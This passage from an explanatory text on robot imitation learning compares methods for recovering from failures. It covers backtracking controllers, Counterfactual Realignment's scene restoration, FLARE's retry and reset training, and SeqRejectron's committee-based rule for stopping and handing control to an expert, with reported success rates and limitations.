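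Suppose our agent slips from (3,1) up to (3,2), moves right to (5,2) and bumps into the wall once. The controller reverses the movements that actually happened rather than the ones the policy commanded, so a retreat of four steps also undoes the slip and returns the agent to (3,1), where the clone has data. But if the agent has bumped into the wall 50 times, the last 50 recorded steps contain no movement, and a retreat of 50 steps leaves it in (5,2). A circling robot would retrace its circle backwards. Early detection is therefore important, and in the experiments the first alarm came on average after 11 to 22 per cent of the time limit.

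Retreating and retrying can also loop, since a deterministic policy that returns to exactly the same state will repeat its mistake. In practice, the arm only approximately returns to its earlier state, and random sampling can change the policy's next attempt. The controller also ignores alarms for a set time after each retreat and, in most of the experiments, allows at most three retreats per run.

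Backtrack doesn't put displaced objects back, and reversing past a grasp reopens the gripper. These limits seem to matter more than missed alarms, since only 29 of 30,000 runs failed without an alarm. SmolVLA still failed in almost a third of the long tasks, nearly always after the detector had raised an alarm. All the tests were in simulation.

### Restoring the scene

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Recovery*, propose a method that can move objects as well as the arm. It is called Counterfactual Realignment and has five steps:

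1. Raise an alarm when the policy's internal signals differ strongly from those in its successful runs.
2. Search the record of the current run for the latest suitable moment before it went wrong.
3. Simulate what the policy would do from there. A program calculates where each action would take the arm and edits the camera images to match. It stops just before the gripper would touch anything, because it can't predict the effects of contact.
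4. Use further simulated runs to find out which displaced objects would change the policy's movements if they stayed where they are.
5. Put those objects back with a motion planner, move the arm to the last simulated position and return control to the policy.

Zhang and colleagues disturbed simulated robots once per run by knocking the arm, making it drop an object, or moving or tipping its target. The method raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO's long tasks from 43.5 to 88.2 per cent, but in this test the program put objects back by editing the simulator's state. Some objects, such as a fallen book and an upside-down bowl, were too wide for the gripper. After an adjustment for how often the arm could really have grasped the objects, the success rate was 81.9 per cent.

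In tests on a physical robot, the method used only the robot's own arm. The researchers changed the instruction, knocked the arm, or rearranged the objects during a run. The policy completed 21 of 100 runs on its own and 90 of 100 with the method. Collisions and emergency stops fell from 21 to 5.

The simulated continuation may not be the main reason for the high success rate. In a comparison on 270 runs, a version that returned the arm and objects to their starting positions succeeded in 88.5 per cent, against 90.7 per cent for the full method. But with the continuation, the robot moved fewer objects per run (0.67 instead of 1.18) and needed fewer further steps (74 instead of 109).

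The method requires depth cameras, a geometric model of the arm, a planner that can pick up and place objects, and successful runs of each task to calibrate the alarm. If a grasp fails or an object is out of reach, the robot asks for help. The tests covered only external disturbances. If the policy's own choice caused the failure, the policy may make the same choice after the recovery, and the robot could repeat the cycle.

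### Retrying and resetting

A robot that has missed a cup needs to reach for it again, while one that has knocked the cup over must first stand it up. In FLARE, Zhao and colleagues treat these cases separately. A *retry* is enough when the objects are still in order and only the arm is in an unfamiliar position. A *reset* is needed when the objects are in a state from which the normal task can't continue.

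Cloned policies often fail to retry because the demonstrations link each arm position to one stage of the task. When the arm is above the plate, the expert is always holding the bowl, so a clone can learn to continue the task from there even with an empty gripper.

To break this link, a program moves the arm to a random position between two parts of a demonstration and then adds a direct path to the start of the next part. The policy trains on the path back but not on the random movement. Like ALVINN's shifted images, these examples are generated using geometry and need no new demonstrations, although the policy still needs retraining. For resets, however, Zhao and colleagues recorded 20 new human demonstrations for each object that the simulated robot had to reset, so this half of FLARE isn't available once the expert can no longer provide demonstrations.

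During a run, a language model that can interpret video decides whether a reset is needed. The table shows average success on four simulated tasks, each run 50 times.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Original policy, π0.5 | 60.5% |
| Retry training only | 70% |
| Retry training and resets | 73.5% |
| Retry training, with a person choosing the resets | 80.5% |

Most of the gain came from the retry examples, the half that needs no expert. The robot reset the lid of a coffee machine or a T-shaped block in more than 80 per cent of attempts, but a coffee pod or a U-shaped block in less than a quarter. On two physical tasks with 40 trials each, FLARE raised success from 62.5 to 75 per cent and from 45 to 55 per cent, but chance could explain these differences.

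FLARE can loop if the language model chooses wrongly between a retry and a reset. In a test on recorded videos, the model chose correctly in 88 per cent of cases for one task and 96 per cent for another. If it mistakes a fallen pod for a missed grasp, the robot may keep reaching for the pod in a way that can't work. The robot can also repeat a reset that keeps failing, so retries and resets both need a limit.

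### Learning when to stop

If no recovery is available, the safest response may be to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a policy that learns in one environment and runs in another, where the same actions can have different effects. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from the first environment, but its recordings from the second include only the states the expert visited, not the expert's actions.

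Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, runs one of the many policies that fit the demonstrations equally well and compares it with a small committee of others. The agent stops at the first state where any committee member would act differently. For example, if the running policy would go right in (3,2) and a committee member would go down, the agent stops there.

A large committee would stop the agent too often, even in the original environment. Goel and colleagues prove that a small one is enough. If we draw K + 1 policies independently from the same distribution and follow one recorded run, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the running policy. The chance that the last one drawn disagrees before all the others is therefore at most 1/(K + 1). If K is 19, the other 19 stop the agent in time in at least 95 per cent of cases. The minimax theorem from game theory then gives a way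 to draw committees that works this well on average against every policy that fits the data, including the expert's own.

The full guarantee limits both how often the agent stops in the original environment and how much it loses before stopping in the new one. It does not depend separately on the horizon, but its constants are large. With 100 states, four actions and the same rule at every step, keeping both figures below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take about 21 million recorded runs from each environment.

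A practical version did much better with only 30 demonstrations. In the experiments, the expert took over whenever the agent stopped. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the clone and the expert this expert takeover closed in the new environment, and how often the agent stopped unnecessarily in the old one.

| Task and change | Gap closed | Runs stopped in the old environment |
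|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| *Crazy Climber*, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| *Freeway*, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| *Space Invaders*, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker, motors at 40% strength | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing the committee carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum. In the other four tasks, a random committee from the same pool did about as well. It mattered more that the members could disagree. In one setting of *Freeway*, the expert took the same action in every training state, so ordinary clones all learned that action and never stopped. In the grid, a committee of such clones would probably agree on "right" in every cell, and the agent would keep bumping into the wall at (5,2). For the walker, training the members to disagree on the states recorded in the new environment raised the share of the gap closed from 16 to 51 per cent.

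Stopping doesn't complete the task, and a large change in the environment can make the agent stop in nearly every run. Stopping also helps only if the alarm comes early enough. When the researchers shoved the walker once at the start, the later states resembled familiar ones and the method recovered nothing. In *Space Invaders*, with an expert that always took its preferred action, a late handover did worse than letting the clone continue.
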